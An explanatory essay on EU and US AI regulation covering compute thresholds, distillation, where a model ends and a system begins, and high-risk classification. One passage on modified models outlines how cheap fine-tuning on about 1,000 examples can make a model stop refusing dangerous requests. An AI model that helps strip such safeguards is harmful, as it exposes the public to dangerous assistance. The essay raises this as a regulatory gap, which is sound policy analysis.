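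Better methods reduce the training compute needed for a given ability, so a fixed compute threshold covers fewer of the models with that ability. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured this reduction by training small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, then testing them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. By 2025, better data had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs had cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44. If that held at large scale, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP with the methods of 2019 would need about 2.3 × 10^23 with those of 2025.

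The experiment's result may not hold for much larger runs. Its largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU's upper threshold, and Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter less for big models. They also think the main value of better designs was to make very large runs possible, a benefit the experiment did not measure.

A more direct example comes from the start-up Magic, which reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, with about 50 times less computing. (A base model has finished pretraining but had no further training.) The run took about half the computing of GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so it only just crossed the EU's lower threshold. Magic then spent about $4 million training a model with ten times as much computing, about 1.6 × 10^24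 FLOP, which is a sixth of the EU's upper threshold. That model beat every publicly available open base model at predicting text.

The pace of improvement also seems to have increased in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a report for the evaluation group METR, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models. On a logarithmic scale, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If better algorithms caused the change, compute thresholds are losing accuracy faster than before. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research to much larger runs. In that case part of the jump came from more compute,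 which a threshold would pick up. The loss figures alone can't show which explanation is right.

As training budgets rise, a fixed compute threshold covers more ordinary models. It also misses some very capable ones, because better methods let developers train them with less compute.

### Two equal models and one teacher

Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability at a small fraction of the cost. In September 2026 an advisory from three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. More generally, Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that a leading model's abilities become widely available in less than a year.

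Suppose Model A, which has 400 billion active parameters, took 10^26 FLOP to train. Model B has 50 billion parameters and learned from 5 trillion tokens, of which Model A wrote 1 trillion. The two models score the same on every test. Model B's training compute depends on what the law includes:

| What the count includes | Model B's total (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10^25 line? |
|---|---|---|
| Model B's own training | 1.5 × 10^24 | No |
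| Model B's training and the writing of the 1 trillion tokens | 2.3 × 10^24 | No |
| All of that and Model A's training | 1.02 × 10^26 | Yes |

Either model would give the same help to someone building a weapon, so a law about danger ought to treat them alike. EU guidance takes the third approach, at least for deciding whether a model counts as general-purpose. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the total for a distilled model includes the computing used for the original. The same rule applies to a quantized model, a copy that stores its parameters less precisely so that it costs less to run.

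Counting the original model's training compute toward a model distilled from it works well when one company makes both, but badly when a rival distils the original through a paid service, because the rival doesn't know how much compute the original took and has good reason to hide where its data came from. The rule can also cover too much, since a tiny distilled model that learned only a few skills would be assigned the original's full 10^26 operations.

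The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 instead covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. At $2 per chip-hour, Model B's 2.3 × 10^24 operations would cost about $3.7 million, so the Act would not have covered it. If Model B's developer had matched Model A through better algorithms, without a teacher model, there would be nothing to add to the compute count under any of these rules.

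### What goes into the count

Ball and Ramakrishnan list several more questions that a law based on training compute has to answer. They complain that each has many reasonable answers and the law must pick one clearly, while training methods keep changing. The EU has gone furthest in trying to answer them. The European Commission will base its enforcement on its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

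The EU counts the computing used to produce synthetic data toward a model's training total. Industry has objected that developers throw away much of the data they generate, so the computing behind it has little to do with the final model. A bigger problem, which Epoch AI also raises, is whether a small model's total should include the training of a large model that wrote its training data. This process is almost the same as distillation. If the rule adds only the computing used to write the data when the process is called synthetic data generation, but all of the teacher's training when it is called distillation, Model B's total is either 2.3 × 10^24 or 1.02 × 10^26, depending on which name its developer uses.

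PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes the EU rule as covering computing that contributes directly to updates of the model's parameters. Training often crashes, and the developer restarts from a saved copy. Read literally, the rule excludes the computing lost in a crash, because it contributed nothing to the final parameters. The rule includes computing used for an experimental technique that the developer applied and kept, even if the technique didn't improve the model.

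Some future models may keep learning while people use them. If all the compute used to run such a model counted, every popular model would soon pass the threshold. For example, a model with 40 billion active parameters that processes 10 trillion tokens a day uses about 8 × 10^23 operations a day, and would pass 10^25 in under two weeks. The EU act's recital avoids this by counting only compute meant to improve the model "prior to deployment", so a model could improve a great deal after release without its total changing.

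The hardest case is a model that other models helped design. Suppose a covered model discovers a much more efficient architecture, and its developer uses it to train a successor below the threshold. By PPC Land's description, the EU would not count the compute used for that research toward the successor's total, because the research did not directly update the successor's parameters. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the successor should be covered because the model that helped design it was, and what should happen if people, or models below the threshold, did much of the work.

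This exclusion covers a lot of computing. Most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or serving users, according to the same Epoch AI review of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, the same year that the final run for its main model shrank.

Clear answers from the EU on how to count training compute would not settle the question in the United States. Two states could both adopt a threshold of 10^26 operations but count differently, so the same model would be covered in one and not the other.

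### What a regulator can verify

An outsider can find out how many chips a company rented and for how long, but not easily what it used them for. Suppose a cloud provider's records show that a developer used 20,000 chips for 180 days, but the developer reports a training run of only 60 days. On the earlier assumptions, 60 days gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, while 180 days gives 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold. The developer may say, quite plausibly, that it spent the other 120 days on experiments, and the regulator would need the company's internal logs to disprove it.

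A company could lower its reported training compute by describing part of its training as research, or by buying synthetic data from another firm, whose compute would not appear in the company's records. It could also stop pretraining early and rely on the model's reasoning at run time. Toner and Fist warned that heavy regulatory duties on large clusters of advanced chips could push developers towards scattered or older chips, which regulators would find much harder to track.

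Most of these choices also make engineering sense. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI kept GPT-5 small because it faced pressure from competitors and lacked the time and computing power to scale further, not because of any law. A regulator that sees a low compute count therefore learns little about the developer's motives, and an anti-evasion rule that depends on intent would seldom apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators to respond by auditing training practices, which would use up scarce staff and impose costs on companies without making anyone safer.

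### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of thresholds have a good reply to much of this, which is that training compute is only needed to identify which models warrant oversight. In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler proposed using it as an initial filter and relying on other evidence to decide what precautions a developer must take.

The filter makes it much cheaper to cover too many models. In the earlier example of 100 products, the loose size test covered 30 products and missed one harmful product, at a cost of $30 million. Suppose those 30 products first face a light check costing $100,000 each, and the check correctly picks out the nine harmful ones, which then incur the full $1 million each. The total is $12 million, the same as for the strict test, which missed four harmful products.

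Even as a first filter, a compute threshold misses models trained with less compute, and distillation and better algorithms expose this weakness. Toner and Fist describe two remedies. A law can set a narrow test and add criteria that bring in other models, such as benchmark scores, development cost or number of users. Or it can cover many models and exempt companies that show they behave responsibly, as American copyright law does for websites that promptly take down infringing material.

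The EU combines compute thresholds with case-by-case judgement. The Commission can designate a model below the upper threshold as posing systemic risk, and a provider whose model is above it can argue for an exemption. The Commission's guidelines allow exceptions in both directions at the lower threshold, so a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still counts as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability but the most suitable basis for now, and says it may use benchmarks in future.

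The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025 by a group of experts Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, reached similar conclusions. It judged compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on development cost, but advised combining it with other measures for most purposes. It considered thresholds based on risk evaluations or a model's observed effects promising, but saw practical problems with them. SB 53 partly follows the report's advice by adding a revenue test for its heavier duties and requiring an annual review of its definitions.

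Regularly reviewing a compute threshold helps it keep up with rising training budgets but does much less to solve the other problems. Raising the threshold exempts ordinary models but also makes it easier for efficient or distilled models to stay below it. Lowering it catches more of those models but also more ordinary ones. Models trained with the same compute now differ widely in ability, so no single threshold can separate the more capable from the less capable.

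Pretraining loss could serve as a second measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes it as a common yardstick for developers and a basis for shared safety standards. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms and data, which a compute count ignores. Writing for Anthropic, Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Anthropic also worries a limit on loss would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Mowshowitz adds that scores depend on the test data and on how a model divides text into tokens, so a regulator could not easily compare companies. Developers also can't know a model's loss before training starts, whereas they can know its compute.

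### Triggers based on what a model can do

The most direct approach is to test for the dangerous ability, for example, whether a model can help a novice grow a pathogen. This test works equally well on distilled models, efficient models and models that gained their skill through reinforcement learning. It can also account for reasoning if testers give the model enough compute.

Ball and Ramakrishnan oppose using this kind of test to decide whether a law applies at all. Experts do not agree on which properties are dangerous or how to measure them, and some of these properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. Their strongest objection is that the law would discourage companies from testing their models, at a time when the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about these risks. If two companies train equally dangerous models, the one that pays for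 thorough tests and discovers the danger becomes subject to the law, while the one that runs no tests stays outside it.

The objection is convincing against a law that relies on capability alone. It is much weaker when testing is the second stage, because every developer above the compute threshold must test, whatever the results. A company could still test carelessly, so it matters who designs and runs the tests. Toner and Fist raised this concern in 2023, when there was no agreed set of tests to require, and recommended building expertise in government and among independent auditors. The EU's AI Office can now evaluate a model itself, though few of its staff are available to do so.

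The two-stage design leaves a gap below the threshold, where nobody has to test. Outsiders can fill some of that gap by testing models on the market, and the Commission can act on what they find. They cannot test a model that a company uses only internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law might cover any developer whose model clearly shows certain highly dangerous abilities, if legislators draft it cautiously. But for an internal model with low training compute, the evidence would have to come from the developer.

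## Where a model ends and a system begins

People can count a model's training compute or test what it can do only if they agree on what belongs to the model. Most people use a model through a product that combines it with instructions, filters, databases and a text interface, and much of the product's behaviour comes from those other parts.

This distinction matters in EU law because providers of models and systems have different duties and supervisors. The Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models. A system provider's duties depend mainly on what the system is for, and national authorities usually supervise the provider. The main exception is a system that contains a general-purpose model built by the same company or another company in its group. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office alone generally supervises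 such systems, but national authorities still supervise some of them, including those that banks provide and those for critical infrastructure.

The AI Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model". Under one of its recitals, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The recital does not settle whether a filter or a set of instructions that comes with a model is part of that model.

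### The proposed definitions

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* looks for the source of this gap. Its researchers screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and searched more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents by hand. They found 83 definitions of an AI system or a similar term, but only 43 of an AI model.

Most official definitions of AI models and systems come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which drew on a standard AI textbook. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of a system's surroundings that the system uses to decide how to act. By 2024 it also described the model as the component that turns inputs into outputs. The newer description suits language models better, since they do most of a system's processing themselves, but the OECD's 2024 document uses "model" in five different senses. The OECD deliberately left liability out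 of its definition of a system, but the EU then used much of that definition in a law that mainly assigns responsibility.

The study proposes definitions for neural networks, which cover almost all the AI that regulators worry about:

- An AI model is a set of trained parameters and their architecture, meaning the exact calculations that use those parameters to produce an output.
- An AI system is one or more models, an interface that takes in inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects these with any other components.

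In practice, a component belongs to the model if it consists of trained parameters. An engineer can usually check this by seeing whether training produced the numbers in a file. The architecture also belongs to the model, because the parameters can't produce anything without it. If several trained parts work together to produce one output and none can produce it alone, they count as a single model.

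### Hard cases

The definitions give these results for the components that cause the most confusion:

| Component | Trained parameters? | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt: standing instructions that a firm gives the model before each conversation | No | System |
| Safety filter that applies fixed rules | No | System |
| Safety filter that is itself a trained network | Yes | Disputed |
| Database that the system searches while answering | No | System |
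| Adapter: a small set of extra weights attached to a finished model | Yes | Model |
| Router inside a mixture-of-experts model | Yes | Model |
| Router that chooses among separate models | Sometimes | System |

Whether a component is part of the model or the wider system depends on how it works, whatever its effect. For example, a firm that wants a blunter chatbot can write "be blunt" in the system prompt or train an adapter on blunt answers. Customers may notice no difference between the two, but only the adapter changes the model.

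The study is inconsistent about trained filters. Under its component-by-component test, they are sometimes part of the model, but its discussion of EU law places filters in the system. Its rule about parts that cannot work alone suggests it would be better to treat a trained filter as a second, smaller model in the same system, because the filter can check text by itself. The same is true of the trained network that many retrieval tools use to find relevant documents, though the documents belong to the system.

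Whether a filter counts as part of the model matters because developers use filters to meet their duties for models. The EU's Code of Practice lists filtering of inputs and outputs among the suitable safety measures for models with systemic risk. A filter on the developer's servers protects people who use the model through its paid service, but it has no effect on copies run from downloaded weights. A safety test of "the model" therefore means little unless the developer states whether the filter was on. The titles of developers' safety documents don't reliably show whether they cover filters. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes safety filters in the product.

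Using a router can affect whether a compute threshold applies. Suppose a developer trains three specialised models with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each and adds a router that sends each question to the best one. Each can answer alone, so they are three models, all below the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the developer trained the same specialists as parts of one mixture-of-experts model, the total would be 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. The three separate models would be subject to the duties that apply above the threshold only if the Commission designated them.

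### Three real disputes

The study applies its definitions to three incidents. In one, a Shanghai court in September 2025 convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion chatbot, of producing obscene material for profit. They had built it on another company's language model and argued that the model could already write such material. The court looked instead at how they had changed the system prompt, set the safety limits and designed the conversations. The definitions support this reasoning, since the developers had changed the system but not the model. The court didn't use these definitions, though, and reached its conclusion by asking who had shaped the chatbot's behaviour.

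The definitions of model and system are useful for analyzing Italy's 2023 order restricting ChatGPT. The country's data protection authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for using personal data in training. OpenAI restored the service after giving users more information and rights, but it did not publicly say whether it had removed or isolated the data. The new information and rights changed the system, but part of the problem was in the model. If different companies had supplied the model and the system, the authority might have directed its order at the one that could not fix the problem.

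By 2024, Clearview AI, an American company, had a database of more than 50 billion facial images, which it converted into numerical codes for matching faces. A US settlement restricted access to the database but let Clearview keep selling its recognition algorithm. Under the study's definitions, the algorithm is a model and the database is part of a system. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia concluded that the codes were themselves biometric data. Whether they were right depends on privacy law rather than on how a model is defined.

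### When a modified model gets a new provider

Developers often publish or license models so that others can train them further. Commission guidelines treat a firm that further trains such a model as the provider of a new model only if it changes the model significantly. A change usually counts as significant if it took more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and licenses its weights to two firms. A firm that trains the model further becomes a provider if it uses more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the original amount. Firm A uses 1.5 × 10^25 and does not become a provider, while Firm B uses 2.1 × 10^25 and becomes one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, Firm B then has to document only its changes and its new training data. But because the original model was above the systemic-risk threshold,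 the Commission presumes that Firm B's version also poses systemic risk, so Firm B takes on the heavier duties for such models as well.

Firm A's position is odd. If it had trained a new model from scratch with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the law would have presumed systemic risk. It instead used that computing to improve a more powerful model, and has no provider duties.

Firm A also needs to know how much computing it took to train the original model. If it doesn't know and cannot estimate this, the guidelines set the cutoff at a third of the legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk. Firm A would be well over that cutoff and would become a provider. The same modification can therefore have different legal consequences depending on what the original developer discloses.

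The one-third test applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies a model. When a developer trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model, however much computing power the extra training takes.

### Whether a share of compute is a sound test

The one-third test amounts to a comparison of token counts under the formula from earlier, 6 × parameters × tokens, because the original training and the modification use the same parameters. If the model in the example is dense and has 400 billion parameters, its developer trained it on 25 trillion tokens, and a modifier passes the one-third threshold after about 8.3 trillion more.

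This makes it a reasonable test for duties about training data. A firm that adds trillions of tokens may well have used material that copyright holders want to know about, while one that adds a few million has probably added little such material.

The amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor test of how dangerous the change is. Someone could train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests using 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, repeated ten times. That would take about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the amount that would make them a provider. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* cites 2024 research showing that light fine-tuning can get around a model's safeguards, and adds that much larger updates might change behaviour less. Some changes need no training, such as altering part of the architecture while keeping the weights.

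Supporters of the rule can reply that every test needs a clear threshold, because a firm has to know before it starts whether it will become a provider. A firm can work out a share of compute from its own plans. The European Commission also wants to spare the great majority of firms that adapt existing models from a provider's obligations, and a high threshold does that.

The alternatives are harder to apply. In one proposal described in the study, Pacchiardi and colleagues would compare a model's behaviour before and after the change. Thousands of small firms would then have to run tests to find out whether the law covered them, and those that ran none could claim not to know. Hacker and Holweg would sort changes by technique, so that system prompts and minor fine-tuning don't count but major fine-tuning and jailbreaking do. According to the study, this only moves the argument to what "major"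 means.

The reply is a good reason to have a clear line, but different duties can use different lines. A law could keep the one-third test for documentation and copyright and add a separate rule against supplying a version of a model that someone has trained to drop its safeguards. This rule would be easier to apply than a general test of behaviour because it covers one kind of change, which the original developer's safety tests could reveal.

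The original developer is the better point of control against people who intend to break the law. If it keeps the model's weights on its own servers, it can refuse to fine-tune the model for them. If it publishes the weights, it should assume in its risk assessment before release that someone will cheaply remove the safeguards.

### When a modified system gets a new provider

For systems, the Act uses no numerical test. SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces the rule, under which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party can become the provider of a high-risk system, one that the Act regulates strictly because of its use. This happens in three ways:

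- The firm puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general chatbot, so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it when assessing whether the system met the Act's requirements, and if it affects compliance with them or changes the system's purpose. The size of the change doesn't matter, so retraining that uses a negligible share of compute can make a firm the provider of a system, though never the provider of a model. The rule therefore covers some firms that the one-third test misses, but only for high-risk uses. Article 25 still doesn't cover someone who removes a general chatbot's safeguards and offers it for conversation.

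Once someone else becomes the provider of a system, the original provider is no longer responsible for that particular system. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council specified what the original provider still owes the new one, including technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a statement is easy to write, so many sellers of general-purpose tools will probably include it, leaving the new provider to show compliance without their help.

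The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model or component for it, setting out the information and help the supplier will give. Free, open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. It is unclear how this will work when the developer of an open model has never heard of the firms that download it.

These rules will apply to listed high-risk uses from December 2027. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain. It also stressed that AI systems change often, which makes it more urgent to know which changes count as substantial.

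### The software firm in the loan case

The software firm in the loan example wrote the agent's instructions and connected it to another company's model. Neither step changed any trained parameters, so the firm built a system and is not a model provider. Fine-tuning the model on 100,000 past applications of 5,000 tokens each would count as changing it under the study's definition. For the 6 × 10^25 FLOP model above, however, this would use only 0.002% of the original compute, far below a third.

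The firm is still the provider of a system that assesses people's credit, a listed high-risk use. A national authority will supervise the system because a separate company made the model. If the model company had built and sold the loan agent itself, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the agent.

The bank starts as a deployer but could easily become a provider by selling the agent under its own name, or by retraining it on the bank's past refusals if the software firm had not planned for that. If the software firm had sold only a general tool for reading documents, the bank would become the provider of a high-risk system by writing a few lines of instructions telling the tool to score loan applicants, because that would change the tool's purpose.

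The case is harder if the model company replaces the model behind its service with a newer one. The agent may start refusing different applicants, though neither the software firm nor the bank has changed anything. The software firm can protect itself by planning for such updates in its assessment and by requiring advance notice and time to test in its written agreement. It could also lose a grace period because of an update. Cuatrecasas' note *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for high-risk systems already on the market before the rules apply. It ends when a system's design changes significantly, and a new model could well count as such a change.

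## Systems classed by their intended purpose

The software firm has heavy duties as the provider of the loan agent because the agent counts as high-risk, a status that doesn't depend on the agent's training compute. The EU AI Act classes systems mainly by intended purpose, the use that a provider states for its system in instructions, contracts and marketing. The provider classifies the system itself before putting it on the market.

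### Five questions for the provider

The fullest guide to classification is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Read together with the act, it gives the provider five questions to answer in order:

1. Is the product an AI system at all?
2. Does the act ban what it does?
3. Is it a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one?
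4. Does its intended purpose include a use listed in Annex III?
5. If so, does one of the exceptions in Article 6(3) apply?

Under the act's definition, an AI system works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Much decision software falls outside this definition. If the bank's staff wrote a rule refusing everyone whose debts exceed 40% of income, the program that applied it would infer nothing and would not be an AI system. This part of the law would not protect an applicant whom the rule refused unfairly.

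The second question covers practices such as social scoring, which the act bans outright. The Digital Omnibus added bans, effective 2 December 2026, on systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that make child sexual abuse material. As the European Parliament and Council drafted them, the bans apply to a seller if making such material is the system's intended purpose. They also apply if such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification, and the seller lacks reasonable safeguards. Few sellers will say their system is meant for this, so most cases will probably fall under the second test. That test depends on what the system can do and how well the seller has protected it, not on how the seller describes it.

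Annex I lists EU safety laws for products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product. The Digital Omnibus narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude software that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

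In a lift, for example, software that sends empty cars to busy floors only shortens the wait, so it is not a safety component. Software that detects a person in the doorway and holds the door is a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent injury. The waiting-time software would also become one, whatever its purpose, if a fault could make the car move while the doors were open. Only the AI Act's definition of "safety component" counts, even where a product law uses the term in another sense, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the draft guidelines. The Digital Omnibus also moved machinery out of the main regime, so makers of AI-driven machines will get their AI requirements through the EU's machinery law, by August 2028.

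Annex III covers systems that are not part of a regulated product. It names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, only the listed uses are high-risk, though the Commission can add uses by delegated act.

The list covers assessing the creditworthiness of people but not of companies. Under the draft guidelines, even a check on an owner who backs a company's loan is not covered, because the company is the borrower. An accounting firm's tool for detecting money laundering is not covered either, because the firm runs it to meet its own legal obligations and the listed law enforcement uses include only those by the authorities and those acting on their behalf. These distinctions are easy to apply, but they leave out people whom a bad assessment could hurt as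 much as it hurts a refused borrower.

### The four exceptions

A system with a listed purpose can still escape high-risk status if it does only one of four limited things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading.
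- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions that an official will need.

All four conditions rest on the idea that the tool does not materially influence the decision. A provider has to meet only one and does not have to show separately that its system is safe, but the Commission wants authorities to read the conditions narrowly. None is available to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their finances, health, reliability or performance at work. They are also unavailable to systems that are high-risk under Annex I.

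Several versions of a lending tool show how this works:

| What the tool does | Likely status under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Turns scanned payslips into text and files them by type | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
| Flags application forms with missing pages | Exempt, for the same reason |
| Finds the bank's lending rules for the loan officer | Exempt, as a preparatory task |
| Corrects the grammar of the officer's finished letter | Exempt, as an improvement to completed work |
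| Marks each document as "useful" or "less useful" | High-risk, because it judges the evidence |
| Recommends approval or refusal to the officer | High-risk, and it also profiles the applicant |
| Scores companies from their balance sheets | Not a listed use |

The software firm's agent reads payslips and recommends a decision. The recommendation determines how the agent is classed, so the firm cannot claim an exception based only on the payslip reading.

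### Duties, and who checks them

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable data for training and testing, and write technical documentation. It must design the system to keep logs, to let people oversee it, and to be accurate, robust and secure. It also needs a quality management system. Before selling the system, the provider must assess whether it meets these requirements, sign a declaration that it does, and, for most Annex III systems, register it in an EU database. After the sale, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents. Deployers such as the bank have separate, lighter duties.

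Most of the checking before sale is self-assessment:

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Annex III, except biometrics | The provider |
| Annex III, biometrics | The provider if it has fully applied official standards, otherwise an outside body |
| Annex I | Whoever the product law requires, often an outside body |

In 2026, the European Parliament and Council added codes for accrediting outside assessors to the act. Of the eight areas in Annex III, only biometrics has any codes, which confirms how narrow the assessors' role is. For the loan agent, the software firm therefore decides whether the agent is high-risk, judges whether it complies, and signs the declaration.

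A provider also decides for itself whether an exception applies. It must write down its reasoning before the sale and register the system. The European Commission says the record must describe the intended purpose, the exception claimed and why it applies, and why the system does not profile anyone. The Digital Omnibus deleted two parts of the registration entry, the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where it sells the system. A journalist or a competitor can still see which exception a provider relies on, but not its reasons. A national authority can ask for the full record.

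National market surveillance authorities carry out most outside checks, after a system is sold. They can evaluate a system that its provider classed as not high-risk and order the provider to bring it into compliance. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules. That wording suggests an honest mistake leads only to an order, so a provider with a weak but plausible written assessment may face little financial risk.

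Self-assessment is a defensible choice for software because thousands of firms sell hiring, teaching and lending tools, and no authority could review each one before sale. But whether the rules apply then depends on the honesty of the party that gains most from avoiding them, so the meaning of "intended purpose" matters a great deal.

### How the Commission reads intended purpose

The act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, promotional or sales materials, statements and technical documentation. In its draft guidelines, the Commission also considers contracts, terms of service and usage policies. An authority could therefore compare the software firm's contracts and policies with what its sales team tells banks.

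The act treats a use outside the intended purpose as misuse, even if the provider could easily have foreseen it. That distinction works for a product with one job but not for a general assistant that can draft a letter, summarise a contract or score a loan application. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and the documents "do not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses", the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

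A provider could object that treating silence about loans as an intention to cover them turns foreseeable misuse into intended use, which the act keeps separate. The objection has some force if the provider describes a few office tasks and does not mention lending, but little if it promises help with "any paperwork", which would include loan files. As with the guidelines on models, the Court of Justice would have the final say.

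Under this reading, the bank in the earlier case, which set a general document tool to score applicants, becomes a provider only if the seller clearly and consistently excluded lending. If the seller says nothing to limit the tool's use, the tool may already be high-risk, with the seller as its provider. A clear and consistent exclusion therefore moves the provider's duties from the seller to the bank.

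### Why a loan officer does not change the classification

The European Commission rejects the argument that a tool is low-risk because a person makes the final decision. Classification under Annex III depends on a system's intended purpose, and a loan agent with a human reviewer is still intended to assess creditworthiness. The act also requires providers to design every high-risk system for human oversight. If oversight removed high-risk status, a firm could avoid all the other requirements by meeting this one.

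Human involvement matters only as evidence about the tool's task. If a tool checks an official's finished assessment for contradictions, the order of work helps show that the tool only improves a completed result. The tool cannot replace that result or change anyone's legal or economic position. If the tool gives the official a specific recommendation before the decision, the Commission considers the tool's role decisive, however free the official is to disagree.

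Classing a system by its intended purpose is sensible for a regulator that has to classify a product before anyone uses it. A provider can't know whether a bank's officers will study every file or approve whatever appears on the screen. The drawback is that the provider has the same duties whether the bank's officers are careful or careless, so the rules for deployers have to account for the difference.

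### The status of the guidelines

The act required the Commission to publish the guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission released a draft on 19 May. The compliance firm Secure Privacy reports that the Commission extended the comment deadline from 23 June to 23 July and promised to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* describes the adoption as having no formal timetable. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so providers are still working from the draft. The draft's section on safety components predates the new definition in the Digital Omnibus.

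### Disclaimers, narrow labels and split products

In the earlier example of 100 products, a purpose test became much less accurate when four sellers of harmful products deleted a sentence from their brochures. The Commission's draft guidelines address three versions of this kind of evasion.

The simplest way for a seller to try to avoid a high-risk classification is to forbid high-risk uses in its terms of service and change nothing else. Under the draft, this fails if the seller's "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning" still promotes those uses. A firm that forbids credit scoring in its terms but shows a loan file in its demonstration video has a high-risk system. Limits on use have to be clear, concrete and the same across all materials.

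This rule is fairly easy to enforce because much of the evidence is public, and an official can read a website in an afternoon. It works less well against a seller that removes the intended use from its written materials and has salespeople explain it by telephone, or one whose product is so well known that its use in lending needs no advertising. Three of the four sellers in the example might still be caught if they deleted only one sentence, but probably none would be if they rewrote their materials thoroughly. A thorough rewrite would also remove their advertising, which would hurt a specialised product but barely affect a general assistant.

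A second method is to describe a tool as doing less than it does. According to the trade outlet PYMNTS, the draft treats candidate ranking and automated job matching as high-risk, but may exempt hiring tools that schedule interviews or parse CVs. The difference can be small in practice. A CV parser that extracts degrees and dates is procedural, but once it sorts candidates by how well their experience fits the job, it makes the kind of judgement that the Commission says cannot be a narrow procedural task.

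An outsider can't tell from the marketing whether a tool qualifies for an exception. An authority has to read the provider's written assessment and probably test the tool as well. The registration requirement gives authorities a list of firms that claim an exception, so they can start with the implausible claims. The list leaves out any provider that never registers because it has decided that its tool has no listed purpose.

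The third method is to divide the product. Suppose the software firm sells one module that extracts figures from payslips, another that compares income with debts, and a third that drafts a recommendation. The first would be exempt on its own. The European Commission treats the modules as a single system if their joint purpose or outputs materially influence a decision about a person, and then exempts none of them. The same applies to AI agents that work together through linked actions. A module keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed outputs that materially influence the decision.

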